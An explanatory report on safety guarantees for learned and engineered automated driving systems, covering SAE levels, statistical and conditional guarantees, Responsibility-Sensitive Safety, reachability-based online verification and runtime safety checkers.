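# Safety Guarantees for Learned and Engineered Driving Systems, and What the SAE Levels Say About Them

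## What a safety guarantee for a driving system means

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a road vehicle on a sustained basis, so nobody on board has to steer, brake or watch the road while it is running. Companies such as Waymo already carry paying passengers this way in several American cities, and in June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for such systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Engineers create much of the software through machine learning, fitting a large mathematical model to recorded examples instead of writing out its behaviour as rules.

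Many safety engineers hold that nobody can give a firm guarantee for a component whose behaviour came from training, whereas engineers can specify, analyse and test a system part by part if each part has written requirements. On that view, engineered cars should have been the first to drive without a human. Other engineers answer that no set of written requirements will ever cover what happens on a public road. The argument depends on the words "learned" and "guarantee", which people use loosely.

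### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of separate modules. One example is a car responding to a van that brakes ahead of it. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data, and a localisation step compares the data with a stored map to find the car's position. Perception turns the data into a list of objects, including a vehicle 40 metres ahead in the same lane, travelling at 18 metres per second and slowing. Prediction extends the list a few seconds into the future and estimates that the van will stop just before the next junction. Planning picks a path and speed for the car, in this case a gentle stop within the lane. Control converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle, and the cycle starts again.

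Each module passes a short, readable output to the next, so if the car brakes late, an engineer can check whether perception reported the van late or the planner reacted late, and repair only that module. But these outputs leave out information. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, points out that a perception module typically passes on only a box and a class label for each object. If the van's rear door is swinging open and a ladder is sliding out, the planner would still receive only "vehicle, 40 metres". Mistakes also affect later modules, so one misread traffic light leads to a wrong plan and possibly a collision. The modules are also built for different goals. As Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, developers tune detectors for average precision, a score for finding and labelling objects, while the planner is meant to drive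 safely and comfortably. A detector can raise its score by getting better at detecting parked cars that don't affect the plan.

End-to-end training removes these hand-designed joints, or at least trains across them. Chen and colleagues define an end-to-end system as a fully differentiable program that turns raw sensor data into a plan or control commands. "Differentiable" means that one can calculate how a tiny change to any of the program's internal numbers would change the error in the final plan. Training uses these calculations to adjust all the numbers together, so even the layers that process pixels come to pick out whatever helps the driving. The idea dates back at least to ALVINN, a 1989 neural network that passed a road image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarse laser range image through 29 hidden units to produce a steering direction. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that the change in the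 2020s was one of scale, with developers now training on millions of hours of driving from large fleets.

Two training methods dominate. In imitation learning, the model receives recorded situations *s*, each paired with the human driver's action *a*, and training adjusts its parameters θ to reduce the average of ℓ(π_θ(*s*), *a*), where π_θ(*s*) is the model's choice and ℓ measures how far that choice is from the human's. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, mostly in simulation, and training strengthens behaviour that earns a high numerical reward, which might add points for progress and subtract them for collisions. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common approach that uses imitation first, to teach competent everyday driving, and then reinforcement learning for the rare and dangerous cases that human recordings seldom include.

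### Learned and engineered as ends of a range

The distinction between learned and engineered driving systems is less clear in practice than in theory, because engineered systems also contain learned components. Nobody has managed to write rules that reliably tell a pedestrian from a postbox by their pixel values, so for about a decade the builders of nearly every serious system have trained neural networks to do it. Modular systems use them too, and Kapse writes that their perception models depend heavily on human-labelled data. A system is engineered if its builders divided it into parts with written requirements and interfaces, then designed and tested each part, including the learned ones, against them.

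Most end-to-end systems also have some visible internal structure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that many influential designs keep explicit intermediate products, such as grids that mark which patches of road are occupied, lists of objects, and sometimes a safety filter. UniAD, a research system from 2023, has recognisable stages for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all organised around the final plan, so it could be called either modular or end-to-end. Guan and colleagues return repeatedly to the question of where to put the interfaces that must stay stable for safety, debugging and evaluation, which a developer has to answer for either kind of system.

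If a network outputs a path several seconds long, a separate program can test that path for collisions, or for leaving the road, before the car follows it. If the network outputs only a steering angle, there is much less to test. A runtime check is a separate program that does this testing while the car drives and can replace or block a bad plan. A compound system joins learned models to such checks or to other separately built modules.

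Almost all driving systems use learned perception, so the disagreement is only partly about learning itself. The remaining disagreement is about planning, where Chen and colleagues found hand-written rules to be the most common approach in modular pipelines, and about how much authority a hand-written check should have over a learned planner. Learned perception still makes safety proofs difficult, because even a perfectly verified planner acts on the list of objects that a trained network gives it.

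### Four things people call a guarantee

An engineer who signs the statement "The car will not hit the vehicle ahead" could mean any of four things, and quite different evidence would disprove each one.

Read literally, the sentence means there is an unconditional proof that no collision will occur in any physically possible circumstance. A single counterexample would refute it. For example, a van doing 10 metres per second might pull out two metres in front of a car doing 30, with no room to swerve. To slow to the van's speed within those two metres, the car would have to brake at about 100 metres per second squared, or ten times the acceleration of gravity (10 g). Ordinary tyres on dry tarmac manage about 1 g. The claim is therefore false of any car in motorway traffic, whoever or whatever is driving, and no engineered system could meet a demand for such a proof either.

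What people can prove is a conditional guarantee, an if-then statement. Suppose that both vehicles travel at speed *v*, that the car needs a time *t* to start braking and then slows at a rate of at least *b*, and that the vehicle ahead never slows faster than *c*, where *c* is the larger of the two rates. The car needs at most *vt* + *v*²/2*b* to stop, and the vehicle ahead travels at least *v*²/2*c* before it stops. There is no collision if

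gap > *vt* + *v*²/2*b* − *v*²/2*c*.

The car has to keep a gap of about 34 metres at 30 metres per second if it takes half a second to react and *b* and *c* are 6 and 8 metres per second squared.

The arithmetic is sound, but every assumption in it can fail on the road. The tarmac may be icy, or perception may never have reported the vehicle ahead. That vehicle may run into a stationary lorry and stop almost instantly, in which case the car needed 90 metres and had 34. None of these crashes would disprove the theorem. Only a collision in which all the assumptions held would refute the guarantee, and it would point to a mistake in the proof or a mismatch between the proof and the car's software. This makes a conditional guarantee hard to falsify. It is also easy to oversell, because a passenger's risk depends on how often the assumptions fail, which the proof does not address. Formal verification,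 the mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated set, has the same limitation, because somebody has to choose the set and the car may encounter inputs outside it.

A fleet operator can instead base a guarantee on driving records. Suppose its cars have driven ten million miles without running into the vehicle ahead. If such collisions happen independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 3/*n*, so the operator can state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.3 per million miles. This is a statistical bound, and a car may well hit somebody eventually even if the bound is correct. One crash would not refute it, but ten crashes in the next ten million miles would come close, since a fleet whose true rate was exactly at the bound would have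 ten or more in only about one in a thousand such stretches. The calculation also assumes that the coming miles resemble those already driven, on similar roads and with software that is no worse.

Regulators have chosen a broader approach, the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, defines this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. In the running example, the top claim might be that the risk of hitting the vehicle ahead is acceptably low on the roads and in the weather for which the company designed the car. Smaller claims would support it, each with its own evidence: track tests of the distance at which perception detects a stopped vehicle, the proof about following distance, component tests of a backup brake, and the bound from the fleet's mileage. A safety case can thus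 use conditional guarantees and statistical bounds as evidence.

No single observation can disprove a safety case. A critic can show that a test was badly done or that the argument missed a hazard, such as scaffolding poles that stick out two metres behind the box the perception system draws around a trailer. A collision counts against the case, but how much depends on whether the argument already allowed for collisions of that kind at that rate.

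The regulation that the UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026 takes this approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A parallel UN text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), requires manufacturers to document a safety case, validate the system in simulation, on the track and on real roads, and monitor it after release. UN News reported that manufacturers have to show that the system poses "no unreasonable risk" and drives at least as well as a competent human. Matching a competent human does not rule out collisions, because competent humans occasionally hit the vehicle ahead.

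### The SAE levels

Each of these guarantees covers a particular driving feature in particular conditions, with or without a person to catch its mistakes. People usually describe that arrangement using the vocabulary in J3016, SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Kim (2026) notes that the standard was written for experts but the public took it up anyway. A revision of the joint ISO version began in August 2023, according to the project page for DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

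The levels rest on a few defined terms. The dynamic driving task is everything required from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic, such as steering and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work. One of SAE's examples is a feature designed to operate a vehicle on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Fallback is the response when a failure stops the system from driving reliably or the car leaves its operational design domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or a person or the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A driverless taxi with a failing component might switch on its hazard lights, pull over to the shoulder, park and call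 for help.

| Level | Who drives | Who is the fallback | Limited operational design domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Person; the system handles either steering or speed | Person | Yes |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | The system steers and controls speed; a person watches the road and supervises | Person | Yes |
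| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | Person, who must stay ready to take over | Yes |
| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | Yes |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | No |

A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can offer level 1 cruise control on the open road and a level 3 feature for traffic jams. At level 3 the person may stop watching the road but must respond when the system issues a request to intervene, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At level 4 the person may be asleep or absent. Level 5 removes the restrictions on place, weather and hour, and covers all road conditions in which a typically skilled human could reasonably drive, so a level 5 car may still pull over and wait out a blizzard.

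People can help a level 4 car remotely. In an example from SAE International, a driverless vehicle stops for an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. SAE classes this as remote assistance, not remote driving, because the system still does all the steering and braking.

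## The case that learned components cannot be guaranteed

Vehicle makers show that conventional software is safe by following ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. In its V-shaped process, engineers write requirements for the whole system and then for smaller and smaller parts, then work back up, testing each part against its requirements. People who think that learned components cannot be guaranteed argue that training breaks this process because it leaves engineers with no specification, no readable design, no safe way to make repairs and no protection against surprises.

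### Nothing to test against

An engineer can require a brake controller to reach a certain deceleration within 0.3 seconds and measure whether it does. A similar requirement for a pedestrian detector would have to state which arrangements of pixel values show a pedestrian, including one in a wheelchair or half hidden by a van. Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe* (2016) that with machine learning "you don't know how to write the requirements." Developers supply labelled pictures instead. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), these examples serve as the component's specification and are always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input.

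Koopman gave the example of a developer who trains a car to avoid people by having staff in orange safety shirts stand around it. The network might learn to detect people by their arms and legs, or by their orange shirts. Either would fit the training pictures, and no written requirement distinguishes the two. Real networks have made this kind of mistake. Google researchers found that one of theirs recognised dumbbells only with an arm attached, and the National Academies describe a classifier that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.

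Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argued in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that written definitions of categories such as "pedestrian" can only be partial, because people understand them partly through examples. An engineer could specify that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall and use that to discard some false detections, but this falls far short of a full definition. They also reviewed the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units and found that about 40 per cent do not apply to learned components at all.

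However, Salay and colleagues advised relaxing the demand for a complete specification where perception is involved, since hand-written rules cannot handle perception either. They still discouraged end-to-end systems. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted the standard's software requirements one by one. The specification is missing because of the task, not the training, so any engineered car that has to see pedestrians lacks it too.

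### Weights that nobody can review

When a component has no specification, an engineer might still gain confidence by reading its design, but a deep network's weights have no documented purpose that a reviewer could check. Training sets these weights, which number in the millions or billions and hold the network's knowledge. Koopman (2018) listed both problems, "no requirements" and "no design insight", in a talk on validating machine learning.

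Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain why testing alone is impractical when failures must be very rare. Commercial aircraft need a rate of catastrophic failure no worse than about one in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50 per cent chance of surviving another *n* hours. Testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and even a thousand copies tested in parallel would need more than a century.

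Regulators can certify aircraft because engineers can explain why each critical property of the design holds, and a feasible amount of testing then supports the explanation. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that kind of understanding infeasible for learned components at present. Matthieu Roy, a dependability engineer at France's National Center for Scientific Research, told IEEE Spectrum in 2016 that nobody would put such an algorithm into a plane, because nobody could then prove the system correct.

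### Repairs that change something else

If a network misses cyclists who carry large boxes, its developers may retrain it with more pictures of them. Retraining changes weights that also help detect prams and motorcycles, so it may alter how the car responds to those. Salay and colleagues add that training can settle on a different solution even with the same data. Developers therefore find it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment, and ten million miles driven without incident by the old network are weaker evidence about the new one.

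Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, made this part of a broader case against pure end-to-end driving. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, set three requirements:

- **Transparency.** A car on a residential street has to trade speed against the risk that a child runs out from between parked vehicles. The public, through regulators, should be able to see how the system makes that trade and have a say in it.
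- **Controllability.** Developers should be able to fix any reproducible mistake immediately, without making the car worse overall, and there should be no "lapses of judgement".
- **Performance.** The mean time between failures must be extremely high, and errors that nobody can reproduce must be extremely rare.

Their evidence on controllability came from language models. They cited signs that GPT-4 had got worse at some point as its developers tried to improve it, which is suggestive but weak evidence about cars. On performance, they cited a Tesla demonstration with roughly one failure an hour, but that figure is from 2023 and cannot settle what later systems can do. Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the answer. They still call learned components crucial, provided that a well-engineered architecture surrounds them.

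A better example is a recall that Waymo filed with the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus now calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. All 3,067 vehicles running the software had the fault. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

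A change to Waymo's prediction disrupted behaviour around school buses that had been fine before, so the earlier evidence about that behaviour no longer applied. But Waymo did not say whether the new method involved retraining, and rewriting ordinary code could have had the same effect. With ordinary code, engineers can trace which other parts use the output they have changed, but they have no comparable way to find out what a repair inside a network will affect.

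### Surprises that the car does not recognise

In a comment on the LessWrong post *proveably safe self driving cars*, Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, raised an objection that would apply even without the other problems. A driving system faces two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from noise in familiar conditions, such as a distant shape at dusk that could be a bin or a child, and Dietterich considers measuring this kind a solved problem. The other comes from meeting something unlike anything in the training data.

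New kinds of objects keep appearing on public roads. A car can respond cautiously to a new kind of vehicle if its system detects that the vehicle is new. To do so, the network must represent the vehicle differently from everything familiar. But the network learns its representation only from familiar things, and nothing guarantees that this representation will separate unfamiliar ones. Dietterich concludes that nobody can prove a system safe in an open world, because safety there would require a perfect measure of what the system does not know.

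*Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes an experiment that shows the problem on a small scale. Researchers trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and then looked at where its 384-dimensional representation placed images from the other four. Most stayed near the centre of the space, away from the known classes, but others landed inside the clusters of known images, where nothing in the representation marked them as new. Dietterich expects large vision models trained on much more varied data to do better. A one-wheeled electric board might be new to such a model, but it would probably have the features to tell the board apart from a bicycle. He still says that no method can be guaranteed to detect all novelty.

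Engineers can test a novelty detector by hiding some known classes from it during training. The test is useful only to the extent that the hidden classes resemble future surprises, and the National Academies point out that nobody can check this before deployment. The critic Marcus made a similar point in practical terms in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, published in 2023 just after a driverless car got stuck in concrete.

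The post's author agreed with Dietterich about open worlds in general, but had made a narrower claim about a car that does not *cause* accidents. Dietterich then suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The author renamed the post to match. Such a guarantee is conditional, so the two sides were closer on this point than they first appeared.

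### Guards around the learned parts

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore conclude that designers should trust learned parts as little as possible and surround them with simpler parts that engineers can verify. They call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with a trustworthiness perspective, in which engineers try to establish confidence in the learned part itself through careful training, analysis and testing.

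Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A learned pilot can fly it in any way, but a conventional navigation system checks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays. The safety argument then depends almost entirely on the conventional systems. Others have proposed the same remedy for cars. Koopman and Wagner, in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, suggest runtime safety monitors written as traditional high-integrity software. The transport engineer Steven Shladover calls for explicit algorithmic guardrails in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*.

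Guarding a car is harder because the guard needs the positions of other road users, which usually come from learned perception. A guard with simpler sensing, like the automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, may avoid this dependence. But Bloomfield and Rushby note that forward collisions are only one hazard among many, and that sudden braking is an unattractive response to most of them. Designers can also add a second perception system of a different kind. If each system failed once in 10,000 demands, and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million. But a scene that is hard for one system may be hard for both, and there is no feasible way to confirm that their failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore speak only of minimising trust in learned parts.

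The National Academies reach a similar position by comparing the best score on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with a common target for safety-critical systems. The best score they cite is 97.0 per cent, while the target is one error in a billion. The comparison is rough, because a car captures many successive images of the same pedestrian and can combine them. They still conclude that machine learning alone will not close the gap, and that engineers will have to build systems that meet the target even though their learned components do not.

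### From "no proof" to "no bound"

These problems rule out a proof that the network is correct, but it may still be possible to put a limit on how often the car crashes by counting collisions during test driving. This doesn't require defining a pedestrian in pixels or reading the network's weights, because a bystander can tell whether the car hit somebody. Unfamiliar objects also turn up during test driving, at whatever rate they occur on those roads, and any crashes they cause are included in the count. Retraining weakens this evidence more than unfamiliar objects do, because the new software has not driven those miles.

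The main difficulty is the amount of driving required. Shladover's article puts human driving in the United States at one fatal crash in about 3.6 million hours. By the 3/*n* rule, an operator would need nearly 11 million hours without a fatal crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its cars have fatal crashes no more often than human drivers do.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to support safety claims for conventional systems with less testing. If examination of the design makes engineers 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults, then *n* failure-free hours of testing can support a forecast of about 10*n* more. Ten thousand hours of testing would cover a first year with 100,000 hours of operation, and that year's record would help to support the next. But the initial 95 per cent confidence has to come from understanding the design. If a system is too opaque for that,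 a bound is still possible but requires more testing.

Simulation can also reduce the test miles needed. In the method Dietterich outlines, engineers estimate the probability *P*(*s*) of each situation *s* in normal driving, then simulate from a different distribution *Q*(*s*) that makes dangerous situations common. Each simulated harm counts as *P*(*s*)/*Q*(*s*) instead of 1, which corrects for the changed frequencies. If a child runs out in one trip in 100,000 but in half of the simulated trips, each resulting collision counts as 1/50,000. In a related study of a runway detector for aircraft, a targeted search put 57.2 per cent of its samples in failure regions, compared with 0.6 per cent for ordinary random sampling. The method's weakness is that unknown unknowns, the situations nobody thought to include in *P*(*s*), contribute nothing to the estimate.

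### Human drivers are unverified too

A driving test can last less than an hour because examiners already know a great deal about people. Someone who avoids pedestrians in July will recognise one wearing a hat in December, but Koopman worried that a network trained in summer might not. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the examiner starts with justified confidence and needs only a short test. This weakens the argument that society should accept a network with a good record because it accepts human drivers, for whom nobody can specify "pedestrian" or inspect the relevant neurons either.

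IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that removing the driver replaces human error at the wheel with human error in coding. A coding mistake can be present in every car in a fleet, whereas a driver's bad habit usually stays with that driver.

If 4,000 people each have a 1 in 4,000 chance of making a certain mistake on any given day, together they will make about one a day. If 4,000 cars share a fault that appears in all of them at once, on one day in 4,000, the average is the same, but the fleet could run for a decade without a mistake and then make 4,000 in a day. The operator could have learned very little from the fleet's clean record, because the usual statistics depend on failures being independent.

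Real faults fall in between, because a car also has to encounter the situation that triggers them. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove into freeway lanes closed for construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The recall covered all 3,871 of the company's vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver.

When cars share a fault, the same repair can fix them all. Waymo restricted freeway driving and had updated every affected car by 29 June, whereas nobody could correct 3,871 human drivers in six weeks. But the repair did not end the problem, and in November the company recalled its whole driverless fleet, by then 4,488 vehicles, because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California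 had barred the cars from its freeways a few days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

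## The case for engineered rules that bound what the car may do

Engineers can prove that a car keeps a safe distance by reasoning about the limits they place on its planner, the program that drives it. They can leave the planner itself unverified, whether people wrote it or training produced it. A set of such limits on distance, speed and manoeuvre is called a safety envelope. If a small, verified program keeps the car inside the envelope, the car has every property that follows from staying inside, even when the planner is a network that nobody can read. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same idea when they advise guarding learned parts with simpler ones. Researchers at Mobileye and at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) have worked out much of the mathematics for cars.

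### A following distance that comes with a proof

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to fill a gap in ISO 26262. That standard deals with hardware failures and software bugs, but a car in which every part works as designed can still crash if its designers gave it a bad driving rule.

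The simplest rule concerns two cars in one lane. In the worst case the front car brakes as hard as it can just as the rear car is speeding up. The calculation needs six quantities:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the time the rear car takes to respond
- a, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time
- b_min, the least braking the rear car then applies
- b_max, the hardest braking the front car will apply

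While it is still responding, the rear car travels at most v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ·a. From that speed it needs (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) to stop. The front car covers v_f²/(2·b_max) before it stops. The smallest safe gap is the difference between the two cars' travel:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if that comes out negative. This is the stopping-distance condition from the start of the report, with separate speeds for the two cars and an allowance for a follower caught accelerating.

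Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), ρ is half a second, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres while responding and 55.1 while braking, and the front car covers 25 while braking, so the gap must be about 40 metres. The two-second rule also gives 40 metres at that speed.

Changing one assumption about braking changes the required gap, even when both cars' speeds stay the same. If the front car can brake at only 4 m/s², it takes 50 metres to stop and the required gap shrinks to about 15 metres. If instead the rear car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², perhaps on a wet road, the required gap grows to about 73 metres.

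Nobody in the rear car knows the true value of b_max for the car ahead. Assuming a higher value makes the proof cover more of what could happen, but it also requires a longer following distance. At the extreme, the rear car has to treat every vehicle in front as if it were already stationary. This requires a gap of 65 metres in the example, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say normal traffic could not flow that way. They want regulators to choose the values, since each one is an assumption that drivers are entitled to make about each other. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, specifies which kinds of assumption about other road users a safety model has to consider, but doesn't set their values.

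### Why it holds for a whole journey

A proof about driving needs a rule for what the car does when the gap gets too short, as well as a distance formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the gap is less than d, and prescribe a "proper response". For the first ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate by more than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped and the situation is still dangerous, it must stay where it is.

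The proof goes by induction. Before the car first sets off, it has not hit anyone from behind and the situation is not dangerous. Suppose both conditions still hold at some later moment. If the gap never falls below d afterwards, there is no collision, since the gap would have to pass through d before reaching zero. If the gap does reach d, it is just large enough for the proper response to end without contact, even if the front car brakes at b_max. The response ends either with a safe gap or with the car stationary and waiting for one. In both cases the starting conditions hold again, so the argument covers a trip of any length.

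With twenty vehicles nearby, the car can work out its proper response to each one separately and obey the strictest. This works only because the rules never conflict. If they also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, a car following a braking lorry could be required to brake and speed up at the same time. The proof would then have to consider all the vehicles together. The paper extends the same method to sideways distances, junctions and roads without lanes.

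*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) modeled the rule for following distance in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and proved that the rule allows no collisions. It also gave a way to turn the verified model into Python code so that the proof carries over to the code.

### Having a crash and causing one

The theorem for a single lane guarantees only that the rear car will not hit the front car, provided the front car never brakes harder than b_max or rolls backwards. No rule could keep a car out of every crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

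RSS has a more modest aim. A car that follows its rules should never *cause* a crash, and if everyone on the road follows them, there should be no crashes. "Cause" here means being responsible for the crash, and responsibility falls on whoever failed to make the proper response. The idea comes from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. RSS uses its parameters to define what counts as reasonable.

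David Manheim built on this in the post about provably safe cars that Dietterich criticised. He proposed stacking guarantees, with a verified operating-system kernel at the bottom, then measured failure rates for the sensors, and RSS on top. He originally wrote that such cars would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. A critic called this plainly false, pointing to slippery roads, misread road layouts and pedestrians. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions, including pedestrians who jump out in front of the car.

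The critic first said that RSS did not mention pedestrians, then accepted that the paper does, but objected that it covers them by assuming that they behave. That objection is largely right. For somebody standing in a residential street, the paper's example allows half a second of acceleration at 2 metres per second squared, followed by braking at the same rate. The person moves 25 centimetres in each phase, so the car has to be able to stop outside a circle around them with a radius of 50 centimetres. A small child who has not noticed the car and keeps accelerating at that rate covers four metres in two seconds. Under the model's definitions, the car might not be responsible for a resulting collision.

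Manheim replied that no driver can avoid everyone who darts out from behind an obstacle, and that RSS gives pedestrians priority on residential streets and makes cars brake for anyone who steps out at a safe distance. This describes the rules fairly, but a careful human slows down near a playground because children do not stop after half a second, and an RSS car will slow down there only if someone has chosen its parameters with children in mind.

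Another commenter asked who causes a crash when a car slides on oil from an overturned lorry, or on ice that the city failed to salt. RSS does not settle such cases, because its theorem no longer applies once the road is too slippery for the car to brake at b_min.

### Checking each plan against every lawful future

RSS represents other people's behaviour with a few fixed numbers. In online verification, the car's computer instead recalculates, many times a second, everywhere each nearby road user could lawfully go. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reports test drives of an early version at Carnegie Mellon University. Matthias Althoff's group at TUM developed the method further and published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff, 2020).

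TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020) explains how the researchers made the computation fast enough. Exact models of every car and pedestrian would take too long to compute, so the software uses simplified models that can move more freely than real road users. The region it computes for a cyclist is therefore somewhat too large, but it contains every place a law-abiding cyclist could be over the next three to six seconds.

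Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe how a car uses these regions:

1. Any planner, learned or not, proposes a comfortable path based on what the other road users will most likely do.
2. The checker finds the last point on that path from which an escape is still certain to exist.
3. From that point it plans an emergency path that stays clear of all the regions and ends somewhere the car can remain safely, such as at a standstill out of the traffic.
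4. The car may drive the first part of the proposed path only when the checker has verified both pieces.
5. If the next attempt fails, the car carries on with the path it already has, including the emergency part, which is still valid.

Step 5 serves the same purpose as the induction in RSS. A state is safe if the car can reach another safe state from it without a collision, so a car that starts with a verified escape path always has one.

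They ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7-series. In some, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. With a foam dummy car in the lane ahead, this planner accelerated the BMW to about 10 metres per second, and the emergency path stopped it directly in front of the dummy. In another test, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The car stayed safe in every experiment, though these were simple scenes that the researchers had set up.

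Pek and Althoff recorded four drives along a 17-kilometre route near Munich with a human at the wheel, then ran the checker on the recordings to find out how often it would interfere in ordinary traffic. They report the drive with the most interventions, in which 98.36 per cent of 6,157 checks passed and 101 failed. They judged 47 of the failures justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car in front or because the measurements were too uncertain. The other 54 were false alarms. The longest lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30 per cent.

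At about 23 minutes per drive, the failed checks total about 23 seconds. This is good evidence that the checker would not have been a nuisance on that route, but an hour and a half of normal driving is unlikely to include a crash, so it provides very little evidence about crashes. TUM also reports that in simulations built from Munich traffic data, the software prevented accidents without making the car drive worse. Benjamin Heydecker, a transport researcher at University College London, described the achievement more narrowly in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, as collision-free travel "in certain specified road and traffic environments".

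Pek and Althoff criticised RSS for depending on other people's common sense and for lacking a formal specification. *Slow Down, Move Over* has since filled part of that gap with a formal specification for following distance. The criticism about common sense also applies in part to Pek and Althoff's own method. Its regions cover other road users' lawful movements, with some adjustment for individuals who misbehave, and if a collision still happens, they claim only that they can show somebody else broke the rules. The method also relies on the sensors detecting every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. A later part of this report covers what happens to such proofs when perception is wrong.

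### A learned driver with a conventional backup

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex pattern. A capable but unverified controller runs the machine, and a switch hands over to a simpler, verified one while there is time to recover, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's example of the unmanned aircraft. The timing matters most, because even a perfect backup is useless if it takes control only two metres from a wall. The pattern came out of work on upgrading control software in running systems. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, cites that work alongside later designs for cars.

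Retraining a learned planner weakens the evidence about how the old network drove, but a proof about a separate checker still holds because the checker has not changed. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed a separate module, the Supervisor, for driving software that includes AI and is updated often. Pek and Althoff accept any planner for the intended path, but exclude machine learning from the emergency planner because people must be able to audit it.

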